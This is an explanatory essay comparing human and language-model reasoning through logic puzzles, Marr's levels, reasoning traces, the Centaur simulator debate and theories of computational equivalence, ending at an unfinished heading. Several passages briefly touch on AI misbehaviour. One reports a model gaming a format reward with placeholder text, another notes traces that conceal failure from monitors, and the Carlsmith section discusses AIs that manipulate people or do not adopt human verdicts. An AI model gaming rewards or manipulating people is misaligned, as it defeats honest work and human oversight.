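# Do Human and Artificial Reasoning Share a Common Basis, and What Would Show That They Are Equivalent?

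## What does it mean to say that human and machine reasoning share a substrate?

Philosophers have studied reasoning since Aristotle, and experimental psychologists since the nineteenth century. For most of that time they had only human reasoners to study. Now they can also study language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and that people use to answer questions, write programs and prove theorems. People who compare the two often assume that human and machine reasoning are the same kind of process, done better or worse. Before asking whether this is true, we need to settle what it means. A small logic problem shows that it can mean several things.

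A box holds coloured marbles. It holds a blue marble if and only if it holds a white one. It holds a white marble or a red one, but not both. It holds a red marble if and only if it holds a pink one. Does it follow that if the box holds a blue marble, it also holds a pink one?

The problem comes from Mondorf and Plank (2024), *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, who gave twelve such problems to five language models. The problems came from *Strategies in sentential reasoning*, a 2002 study in which Van der Henst and colleagues asked people to think aloud with pencil and paper available. Every person solved the problems, though not always for the right reasons. The models, all from 2023, were right between 40% and 57% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) still reports significant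 difficulties for every model it tested on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. But models improved quickly, and a year later Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, measured 94% accuracy on such puzzles for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Suppose a person and a current reasoning model both get the marble problem, and both answer no. The person draws a row for each of the two ways of filling the box, with blue and white in the first and red and pink in the second. The row with the blue marble has no pink one, so the conclusion fails. The model writes that if there is a blue marble, there must be a white one, so there is no red one and therefore no pink one, and the conclusion fails. What do the two have in common besides the answer?

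Human and machine reasoning both fit a deliberately minimal definition of reasoning as moving from some claims to others that they support. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Deductive reasoning*, defines deduction as a "mental process". That works in psychology, but here it would settle the question about machines by wording alone. The minimal definition still excludes someone who remembers the answer from an answer key, because that person doesn't reach the answer from the premises.

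Premises can support a conclusion to different degrees. In deduction, support means validity, which requires the conclusion to hold in every possibility in which the premises hold. A doctor who infers a likely disease from symptoms relies on weaker support. Johnson-Laird (2010) points out in *Mental models and human reasoning* that validity is not enough for good reasoning, because infinitely many valid conclusions follow from any premises and most of them are silly, such as a premise repeated three times. People look for conclusions that are new and economical.

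### Three readings of "epistemic substrate"

Let a reasoner's epistemic substrate be whatever in it forms, tests and revises its judgments. Do the person and the model share one?

If "substrate" means physical material, human and machine reasoning do not share one, since people have neurons and models run on chips. Nobody defends the claim in this sense, but it still causes confusion because it is the ordinary sense of the word. *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (2026), for example, describes current work on machine intelligence as resting largely on a "substrate independent" view of cognition. That view is a form of functionalism, which holds that a mental state's causal role, not its material, makes it the state it is. Someone who says that people and machines share a substrate may therefore agree with someone who says that the substrate does not matter.

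On a second reading, sharing a substrate means using the same representations and the same operations on them. In the marble problem, the person laid out two possibilities side by side, while the model followed one supposition to its end, so their procedures differed, at least on paper. Diagrams like the person's made up 34% of the strategies that Van der Henst and colleagues recorded. Mondorf and Plank found none in 300 model answers, and attribute the difference to the human participants having pencil and paper. But 21% of the human strategies followed a supposition, as the model did, so another person's written solution might have matched the model's line for line.

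The process beneath the written steps is harder to establish, and psychologists disagree about it even for people. Some think people extract the logical form of the premises and apply formal rules to it. Johnson-Laird's own theory is that people build a mental model of each possibility and draw the conclusion from those models. In a test he cites, objects A, B and C stand in a row from left to right, but the reasoner is told only how A stands to B and how B stands to C. D stands in front of A and E in front of C, and the task is to work out how D stands to E. With formal rules, one must first derive that A is to the left of C. If E stands in front of B instead, that step is unnecessary, so the rule theory predicts an easier problem. Experiments found no reliable difference. This is decent evidence against one version of the rule theory, though it is presented by the proponent of a rival theory,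 and the rule theory still has adherents. Anyone who claims that a machine does or does not reason by "the human process" therefore has to say which process they mean. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people and language models rely on a shared kind of process in everyday reasoning, but they note that researchers can directly manipulate internal representations only in the models, not in people.

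The third reading concerns answerability to evidence and norms. A judgment is answerable if something would make it right or wrong, and if the reasoner would change it for reasons that bear on whether it is right. The first condition is easy to meet, since even a stopped clock is right or wrong about the time. One way to test the second is to change the second premise of the marble problem, so that the box holds a white marble if and only if it holds a red one. The conclusion now follows, and a reasoner whose judgment depends on the premises will switch from no to yes. Another test is to see whether the reasoner responds differently when someone points out a real mistake in a step than when someone merely insists that there is one. A person using a diagram and a model using a chain of suppositions could both pass these tests.

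Sharing a substrate in one of these senses does not imply sharing one in the others. Two people with the same kind of brain can reason differently, one by drawing diagrams and the other by following suppositions. The same procedure can also run on different materials. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, gives the example of a sorting procedure that can run as code on a laptop or be carried out by someone shuffling index cards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* adds pulleys and levers as possible materials.

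Matching answers are even weaker evidence of a shared substrate. The smallest model that Mondorf and Plank tested was right 47% of the time but never gave sound reasoning. Cognitive scientists distinguish weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, where they also use the same procedure.

The difficult inference is from shared process to shared answerability. A pupil who has memorised the chain "blue, white, no red, no pink" can recite it just as well after the premise has changed, so sharing a few steps proves little. If a machine shared every operation with a person, including those by which the person notices and corrects mistakes, it would seem unreasonable to deny that it answers to evidence. Some philosophers still deny it, on the grounds that the machine's symbols are not about marbles or anything else, and a judgment about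 nothing cannot be right or wrong.

### Marr's levels

The standard vocabulary for such distinctions comes from David Marr, a vision neuroscientist who proposed in 1982 that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI.

Marr's computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with how a computer works. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approach that solution, and the implementation level describes how matter carries them out. For a bird in flight, the three levels cover, in order, the laws of lift and drag, the pattern of flapping or soaring, and the muscles, bones and feathers. Marr also used the example of a cash register. The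 order in which a cashier rings up the goods does not affect the total, and from facts like this we can tell, without opening the machine, that the problem it solves is addition.

Both solvers of the marble problem have the same computational description, which is to decide whether the conclusion holds in every possibility that the premises allow. Their implementations differ, and so do their algorithmic descriptions, since one solver uses two rows and the other uses one chain.

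The first two readings of "substrate" correspond to Marr's implementation and algorithmic levels. The third doesn't correspond to any level, because a computational description supplies a norm but can describe a system that never responds to that norm. A good computational description also doesn't settle what happens at the levels below. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that, for logic and grammar, symbolic descriptions can remain useful at the computational level even if the underlying procedure is not symbolic. Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Deductive Reasoning*, drew a similar distinction for people, between accounts of what they compute when they deduce and accounts of how they do it.

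The levels are harder to separate in practice. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and they cite earlier theorists who wanted to split the middle level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on numbers, so a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. For position *i* the network computes a query vector *q*ᵢ, and for every position *j* up to and including *i* a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. The weight that *i* gives to *j* is

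*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and the sum runs over the same positions. Attention adds up the values in these proportions. A further small network transforms each vector separately, and the next layer does it all again. From the last vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text.

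During the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text so far is the marble problem followed by "so there is no red marble, and therefore no", a good prediction requires the last position to use the premise linking red to pink. Nobody writes a rule of logic into the network, so whatever makes the last position use that premise comes from training.

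This complicates Marr's top level, because "the problem the system solves" could mean the task the user sets or the one the system was trained on, and that training can affect how it performs the user's task. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. Although counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text and therefore easier to predict.

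### Reasoning models and reasoning traces

In 2022 researchers found that models did better on arithmetic and logic when asked to write out intermediate steps. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had trained its o1 models to do this at length before answering. *Exstill* (2026), which sketches this history, reports that the strongest open models now do it by default and that providers sell "thinking" in adjustable amounts. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and the text they write before answering is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

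The training differs from what came before mainly in what it rewards. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) explains that ordinary chat models learn to give responses people prefer, while reasoning models learn from rewards for solutions that a program can verify as correct. In a small and unusually transparent example, Xie and colleagues had a modest model repeatedly attempt fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each attempt gained 1 point if the trace and the answer were in the required places and lost 1 if they were not. It gained another 2 points for a correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for a missing or unreadable one. An algorithm then made high-scoring kinds of output more probable. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and the typical output grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first thousand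 steps of training. Larger projects produce much longer texts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports an average of over 10,000 tokens per attempt during training.

That reward does not depend on whether the reasoning steps are sound. Under early versions of the rules, Xie and colleagues found the model guessing repeatedly or writing phrases like "thinking process here" in place of its reasoning. They tightened the format rules in response, but the reward still depended only on format and the final answer.

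The model produces a trace token by token, in the same way as any other text, so the trace is not a transcript of what happens in the network. It does affect the model's reasoning, though, because every token becomes input for the tokens that follow, and writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it later. The person's diagram is a fair comparison, since it also comes from reasoning and feeds back into it, while leaving out most of what went on in the person's head.

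Traces can also vary a lot while the answer stays the same. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two attempts by one model at the same puzzle, the first diffuse and the second focused. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that people's traces tend to lose coherence when their reasoning fails, whereas a model's can stay coherent, making the failure hard for a reader to see.

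### Understanding and felt experience

The person with the marbles may have felt some satisfaction when the second row was complete. Whether the model has any felt experience is a separate question from whether it reasoned. People often make inferences without being aware of the steps, so psychologists can't settle by introspection whether human reasoning uses formal rules or mental models, and they still argue about it.

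Understanding is also different, because it requires grasping what a claim means and how it bears on other claims, well enough to use it in new cases. The marble problem hardly tests this. The answer stays the same if made-up words replace the colours, so a correct deduction shows some grasp of "if" and "or" but almost none of marbles. The same is true when a person solves the problem, though everyone already has other grounds for assuming that the person understands what marbles are.

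The question of whether people and machines share an epistemic substrate is about reasoning and understanding. Felt experience may well depend on other facts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides Marr's implementation level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. Someone who ties experience to one of these can deny that any existing language model has it and still hold that some of them reason. The philosopher John Searle, however, held that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. If he was right, a machine that could never be conscious could not understand anything.

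## Which common arguments assume that the two are comparable?

People rarely argue outright that human and machine reasoning are the same kind of process. More often they assume it while arguing about something else. From long experience with people, we know roughly how their behaviour depends on their reasoning. Four common arguments assume that a machine's behaviour depends on its reasoning in the same way.

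### From exam to ability

A child who gets thirty long multiplications right can almost certainly do long multiplication. It is natural to conclude the same about a language model with the same score. Written out in full, with the usually unstated premise in italics, the argument is:

1. People who pass this exam have the ability it tests.
2. The model passes the exam.
3. *Passing depends on the ability in the model as it does in people.*
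4. Therefore the model has the ability.

The premise in italics is safe for children. No child could memorise every exercise in print, and a child who can multiply 34 by 27 can usually multiply 43 by 72. Exams are informative about people partly because human memory is limited. A language model may have been trained on a vast number of exercises, and we can't assume that its skills go together in the same way.

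*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine perform at human level, credits it with human-like mechanisms, and then explains its output by the theory that explains people's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts Descartes' view that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. For centuries only people could use words this way, so it did little harm to assume that the sign would mean the same in a machine.

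If being able to multiply means only reliably getting products right, the premise is easier to satisfy but still needed, because the exam samples thirty products and the ability covers all of them. A firm that wants a model to check invoices needs only the weaker premise that the model's exam score predicts how well it checks invoices, which the firm can test on a few hundred old ones.

### From model to person

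Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some psychologists would like to try them on a language model first. Their argument is:

1. In many experiments, the model has given the responses that people gave.
2. *A change in the experiment would affect the model's responses as it would affect people's.*
3. Therefore the model's responses in a new experiment show how people would respond.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt so far with a model called Centaur, which they presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as repeated choices between slot machines with unknown odds. They then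 trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on these texts, scoring it only on its predictions of what participants chose. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, 0.15% as many as the original ones.

They held back a tenth of the participants and some whole experiments for testing. As in ordinary training, they measured the average of −log *p*, but here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the choice a participant actually made. Centaur's average of 0.44 on the new participants corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 64%. The table converts their other results in the same way. Psychologists built each of the specialised models for a particular kind of experiment.

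| What the models had to predict | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar planning game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its predictions were weakest in logical reasoning, the domain closest to the marble problem, though they were still better than Llama's. Centaur's success was mainly in predicting choices in games of learning and chance.

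Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. The rule "they will choose what they chose last time" predicts almost every choice of a player who switches once, but a program that played by this rule would never switch. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. They compared its choices with data from a simple learning model rather than from people, but people do reliably switch.

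The two groups disagree about another game. Players choose between two slot machines either once or six times, and people explore more when they have six choices. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play and found scores and exploration similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine and found no sign that the number of remaining choices affected its behavior. A model can match people's overall results without showing the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

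Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how well Centaur understands instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they changed multiple-choice questions from its training to include the instruction "Please choose option A". A cooperative person would choose A every time. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions, and Ding compares it to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. This bears directly on the premise in italics because new experiments usually come with new instructions.

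Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that Centaur's fit to human choices is unremarkable. They gave five ordinary language models a description of the planning game's rewards, and the best model averaged 0.54, against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the documents these models could consult included reward information about the current round, which players don't have when they choose. Without that information, the figure rose to 0.669, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against Centaur.

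Other critics object to the larger conclusion that Centaur tells us how people think. Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, suggested this conclusion by titling its press release *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. Binz largely conceded this, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but could serve as a benchmark for theories.

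Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way, to revise a theory of how people choose between two products using expert ratings. According to the original theory, people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this theory got wrong, in which people sided with the most reliable expert against the majority. A revised theory that blended the two rules fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. For this purpose, Centaur only had to show which choices were predictable.

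Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller reply in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Three of them had worked on Centaur, and Strittmatter had co-written the criticism by Namazova and colleagues. They ran a program in which language models designed experiments to separate two rival theories of product choice. Centaur supplied the responses, and the program rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, they tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with people. The mean squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories they had started with. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator used this way does not need to reproduce human behaviour precisely, as long as it is accurate about whatever distinguishes the theories.

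That premise is much weaker than the one in italics, and this result supports it, though only for a single run on a task close to Centaur's training. The task also gave no feedback and consisted of unrelated choices, so some weaknesses critics had found could not show up. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from the training data or the theories begin to make similar predictions. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which proposes simulating specific kinds of participant, such as a 30-year-old with obsessive-compulsive traits, also calls for continual checks against new human data. Researchers who use a simulator with such checks don't have to believe that it thinks like a person. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

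### From trace to thought

A pupil who hands in a page of working has usually gone through something like the steps on the page. A reasoning model's trace can look just like the pupil's page, which suggests this argument:

1. The trace reads like a series of reasoning steps.
2. *Text like this comes from steps like these in the model, as it usually does in people.*
3. Therefore the model went through those steps.

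Readers tend to assume, without noticing, that human and artificial reasoning are comparable. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. They call the equivalent response to text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

Another reason for caution is that a language model learns from human text, so its traces would resemble human working under many different hypotheses about how it produces them. The traces may still be accurate, since going through the steps may be the most effective way to write them well. Experimenters can test whether a given model does so.

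Readers often do not need to know whether a model's reasoning trace reflects the process that produced its answer. They can check each step of the model's solution to the marble problem against the premises, wherever the step came from. Someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour does have to assume something about the model, but only that the trace usually contains some sign when the model is about to do something harmful. That could be true even if the trace left out most of the process.

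### From shared concepts to shared extension

An AI trained on human writing learns to use words such as "honest" and "fair" much as people do. It is tempting to expect that it will also apply them as we would to cases that nobody has yet met:

1. In familiar cases, the AI applies human concepts as people do.
2. *It extends them to new cases by the method that people would endorse on reflection.*
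3. Therefore its verdicts on new cases will be ones that people would endorse on reflection.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) asks what it would take to make the premise in italics true, instead of assuming it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is writing about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Philosophers often extend concepts to unfamiliar cases by adjusting general principles and intuitions about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together. Carlsmith compares the familiar cases to training data and the unfamiliar ones to inputs outside it.

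Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We may still care that an AI extends them in our way, even though we can't say exactly what our way is. If so, an AI could be excellent at logic and science and still reach verdicts that we would reject, without having made a mistake that it could discover. This is why Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy and not just correct philosophy.

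Carlsmith then distinguishes being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably be able to, since a superintelligent system would know how people would extend their concepts. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is similarly optimistic, arguing that AI can plausibly mimic whatever enables people to know things about philosophy. But a system can predict our verdict without adopting it, so Carlsmith regards disposition as the main problem.

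For many purposes, AI reasoning would only need to match human reasoning roughly. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, "schmonesty", which it extends by a slightly inhuman method, "schmilosophy". This AI could still behave honestly in every case that matters. We can see without subtle philosophy that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives.

Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose an AI can foresee that a person will say yes to one wording of a question and no to another. It can't find out which wording is manipulative by asking, because the answer could also depend on how it words that question. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that in such cases an AI's concepts and methods may have to be very close to ours.

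A reader argues in a comment below the essay that people disagree so much in philosophy, even within one tradition, that many of their methods must be wrong. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different methods and replies that one must then specify whose method the AI should follow. This weakens the argument, because "the method that people would endorse" may not pick out a single method. Carlsmith also suggests letting AIs reflect on their principles in a contained setting to see what they conclude, which would test the premise directly.

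### Human reasoning as the template

Sceptics often rely on the same link between reasoning and behaviour. They note that people use some feature X to judge and that the machine lacks X, then conclude that the machine does not judge. Their unstated premise is that because judging depends on X in people, it depends on X in every reasoner.

Da Pelo and colleagues come close to this when they score Centaur's cognitive plausibility on the planning game. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. They give Centaur credit for keeping earlier events available, but none for memory capacity, because people can hold only three or four items in mind and Centaur has no such limit. They also mark it down for predicting people's choices better than the specialised model that serves as the human baseline,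 because their formula penalises a difference in either direction. Centaur scores 0.42 out of 1 overall.

Much of this criticism is fair if Centaur is judged as a model of people. Critics quoted by Science (2025) complained that it recalls too many digits, which is a fault in a model of human memory but would be an advantage in a reasoner. Da Pelo and colleagues go further and say that current AI systems don't qualify as "cognitive" on a notion of cognition that requires suitable internal structure. They compare such systems to aeroplanes, which don't explain how birds fly. But aeroplanes do fly, and a system that doesn't explain human reasoning might still reason. A similar question applies to the seven "fault lines" that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc draw between human and machine judgment, namely whether each human feature is necessary for judging or is only how people happen to do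 it.

A sceptic can avoid the problem by showing that the task itself requires X. To learn which spaceship to take, any player must somehow connect the first choice with the treasure that follows, so it is reasonable to demand a memory that lasts that long, but not one that also forgets. A sceptic who only wants to keep a hospital from using an unreliable model needs no theory of judgment, since a record of the model's errors on similar patients would be enough.

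## What would count as equivalence, and what evidence could show it?

Someone types the numbers 1 to 5 into a computer and gets the same numbers back. For 6 the computer returns 126, for 7 it returns 727 and for 8 it returns 2,528. One program that behaves like this takes the input *n* and computes

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

For the first five inputs one of the brackets is zero, so only the final *n* is left. For 6 the brackets multiply to 120, and adding 6 gives 126. For 7 they multiply to 720, and adding 7 gives 727. But perhaps the programmer wrote

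(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + (2*n* − *n*)

instead, which gives the same output for every *n*. The example comes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, and Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, uses it to distinguish two grades of equivalence.

Programs P and Q are weakly equivalent if P(*x*) = Q(*x*) for every input *x*. They are strongly equivalent, in Buller's sense, if they are weakly equivalent and a map *f* pairs their intermediate states one to one such that whenever P would take a system from state S₁ to state S₂, Q would take it from *f*(S₁) to *f*(S₂).

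The two polynomial programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Suppose each performs one operation at a time. For input 6, the first program finds five differences (5, 4, 3, 2 and 1), multiplies them in four steps (20, 60, 120 and 120) and adds 6, so it produces nine intermediate results. The second program also doubles 6 to get 12 and subtracts 6, so it produces eleven. The intermediate states of the two programs therefore can't be paired one to one.

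Even weak equivalence is hard to establish by testing. A program that returned its input would match both of these on the numbers 1 to 5 and give a wrong answer for 6. Experimenters can try only some of the inputs, so any claim that a model and a person are weakly equivalent is partly an extrapolation.

Flanagan was willing to accept both polynomial programs as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses about what happens inside the computer, and at most one is true. He compares the programs to Ptolemy's and Copernicus's accounts of the planets. Either program can be used to predict the next output, but Buller is surely right if the question is whether two reasoners work in the same way.

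### From programs to whole systems

Buller's definition compares two procedures that the same system could run. Comparing a person with a machine requires a definition that covers two different systems, and the usual one comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. As Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind, Body, World*, two systems are equivalent if they compute the same function, use the same algorithm, and run it on the same functional architecture. The functional architecture consists of the basic operations and the kind of memory from which a system's procedures are built.

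The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a third polynomial program ends with + (*n* + 5 − 5). For input 6, it passes through 11 and 6 where the second program passes through 12 and 6. Both programs have eleven intermediate states in sequence, so a map of Buller's kind exists, at least if we take his wording literally. But one program doubles a number where the other adds five, which makes them different algorithms on Pylyshyn's definition. Maps are easy to construct if we can choose them freely, and some philosophers have argued that with enough freedom any object implements any program.

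Pylyshyn's 1984 book chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* explains why the architecture matters. Some machines can fetch a stored item directly by its name, so a lookup takes about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, which keeps its symbols in a row on a tape, can imitate each of these steps, but the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the number of entries. In Pylyshyn's view, the Turing machine is imitating the machine that runs the original algorithm, not running that algorithm itself.

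With enough paper and patience, a person can work through any program by hand, but this is little evidence of how that person ordinarily thinks. Similarly, a language model's ability to write out a textbook method may be little evidence of how it ordinarily reaches its answers.

On the three-part definition, a person and a language model are strongly equivalent only if their basic operations match. Engineers know a model's lowest-level operations because they wrote them, although these may not be the right units for describing its reasoning. The basic operations of human thought are much less clear. In *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a later chapter, Dawson mentions that he once listed 24 proposals for the architecture of human thought. Psychologists have therefore not established enough about people to justify flatly asserting or denying strong equivalence in this sense.

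We can learn more about the second part of the definition, the algorithm. Pylyshyn identified three kinds of evidence that go beyond matching answers: the intermediate states a system passes through, which problems are harder for it, and the mistakes it makes.

### Thinking aloud

The best-known study of intermediate states used the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver learns at the start that D is 5. The right-hand column is then 5 + 5, so T is 0 and the solver carries 1. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. The solver could work on that column next or jump to the one in which O plus E gives O. This is possible only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. Either order should lead to 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, so the answer will not show which column came first.

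Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, asked people to think aloud as they worked on such problems. Dawson describes one participant who solved the DONALD problem in twenty minutes and produced a transcript of 2,186 words. Newell and Simon broke the transcript into short phrases and inferred which facts the solver was tracking and which operations he was using. They then drew a graph in which each node represented a state of knowledge, such as "R is odd". A link to the right represented an operation, such as finding a column that contained a particular letter and working through it. When the solver reached a dead end and went back, they drew a link downwards and continued from the earlier state. The finished graph had 238 nodes.

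They then wrote a program that could solve the problem and generate its own graph. It consisted of 14 rules of the form "if memory contains this, do that", and only one rule ran at a time, when its condition was met. The program reproduced 75 to 80 per cent of the person's graph.

Matching so many of the man's states in the same order is much better evidence than matching his answer, because many programs can solve the sum but few would go through those states. The evidence is also stronger because 14 rules covered most of the 238 nodes, whereas a separate rule for each node would have explained nothing. However, Newell and Simon tested the rules on the same transcript they had derived them from, so the result does not show how well the program would match a new transcript, even one from the same man.

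The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded in 1977 that people often do not report their thinking accurately. In experiments that Buller recounts, participants failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced their responses. People who had only read descriptions of the experiments guessed the same explanations that the participants gave. This suggests that the participants were also guessing, using everyday theories about what influences people.

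K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that the finding does not apply to slow, deliberate work, in which people can report what is currently in their short-term memory. The DONALD problem is this kind of work, so the transcript is probably a fair record of what the solver was attending to. Buller's second objection, that even an accurate report stops well above the level of elementary steps, is harder to meet. Someone solving a logic problem may truthfully say that they noticed a rule applied, but noticing this is the result of finer processes, and many different programs could produce it. A person who says "so there's no red marble" could have reached that conclusion by applying formal rules or by picturing the possibilities.

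Pylyshyn largely accepts this, noting that people leave out states and sometimes add rationalisations afterwards. He infers that if there is good evidence of a state partway through a supposedly basic operation, the operation is not basic, but that the lack of such a report does not show that it is basic. The same caution applies to a reasoning model's trace. But experimenters can intervene on a model's internal states and see whether the answer changes, which they cannot do with a person.

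### Difficulty and errors

To gather relative complexity evidence, a researcher ranks problems by how many steps a program needs to solve each one and compares this with a ranking by how long people take. How the time changes from one problem to the next matters much more than the number of seconds, which depends on the machine.

In Saul Sternberg's classic memory experiments of the 1960s, participants saw a list of one to six digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last digit, they saw a test digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list slowed yes and no answers by the same amount, and the test digit's position in the list made no difference. If people checked the remembered digits one by one and stopped at a match, the time for a yes would rise only about half as fast as the time for a no, because with a list of six they would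 check 3.5 digits on average for a yes and all six for a no. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding the digit.

Buller uses this result to argue against another way of choosing between equivalent programs, preferring the simplest. If people search wastefully even in such a small task, we cannot assume they use the most economical procedure in a larger one.

Some differences between programs can't be detected from timing. Pylyshyn treats a fixed sequence of steps as interchangeable with one bigger step, as long as each step takes the same time whatever the input. All three polynomial programs then have the same pattern of difficulty, because the extra steps add a constant amount of time. A loop that repeats more often for longer inputs would change the pattern. Pylyshyn therefore regards a matching pattern of difficulty as necessary but not sufficient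 for strong equivalence.

Errors can reveal details that timing and correct answers would not. When people see letters very briefly, they mistake E for F more often than F for E. In *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, Dawson suggests that this happens because people recognise a letter by accumulating its strokes. Missing the bottom stroke of an E leaves an F, but a missed stroke cannot turn an F into an E. According to Pylyshyn, researchers who studied children's subtraction mistakes needed a large number of very detailed rules to account for them, although the mistakes look careless at first.

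Different processes can produce the same error. Animals that have learned to find a reward in one corner of a plain rectangular arena will, once disoriented, go to the diagonally opposite corner just as often. The two corners look alike, with the short wall on the same side, so the animals appear to be using the shape of the arena. Some still make this error even when a coloured wall distinguishes the corners. Dawson notes that programs that manipulate symbols, neural networks and simple robots have all reproduced it. The error is good evidence against a model that never makes it, but it does not rule out some very different models that do.

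Buller goes further and argues that errors can never help researchers choose between the programs he is concerned with. These programs are all weakly equivalent to the person, which means they give all the person's outputs, including the wrong ones. His conclusion follows from this definition, but he accepts the psychologist Myra Smith's point that real theories never agree on everything. In practice, researchers compare theories that fit the data so far but disagree about untested cases, where people's mistakes can be strong evidence for one theory over another. Strictly speaking, this tests weak equivalence on more inputs. Still, if a model makes an unusual mistake that its designers did not build in, this suggests that it shares something of the human process.

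### Cognitive penetrability

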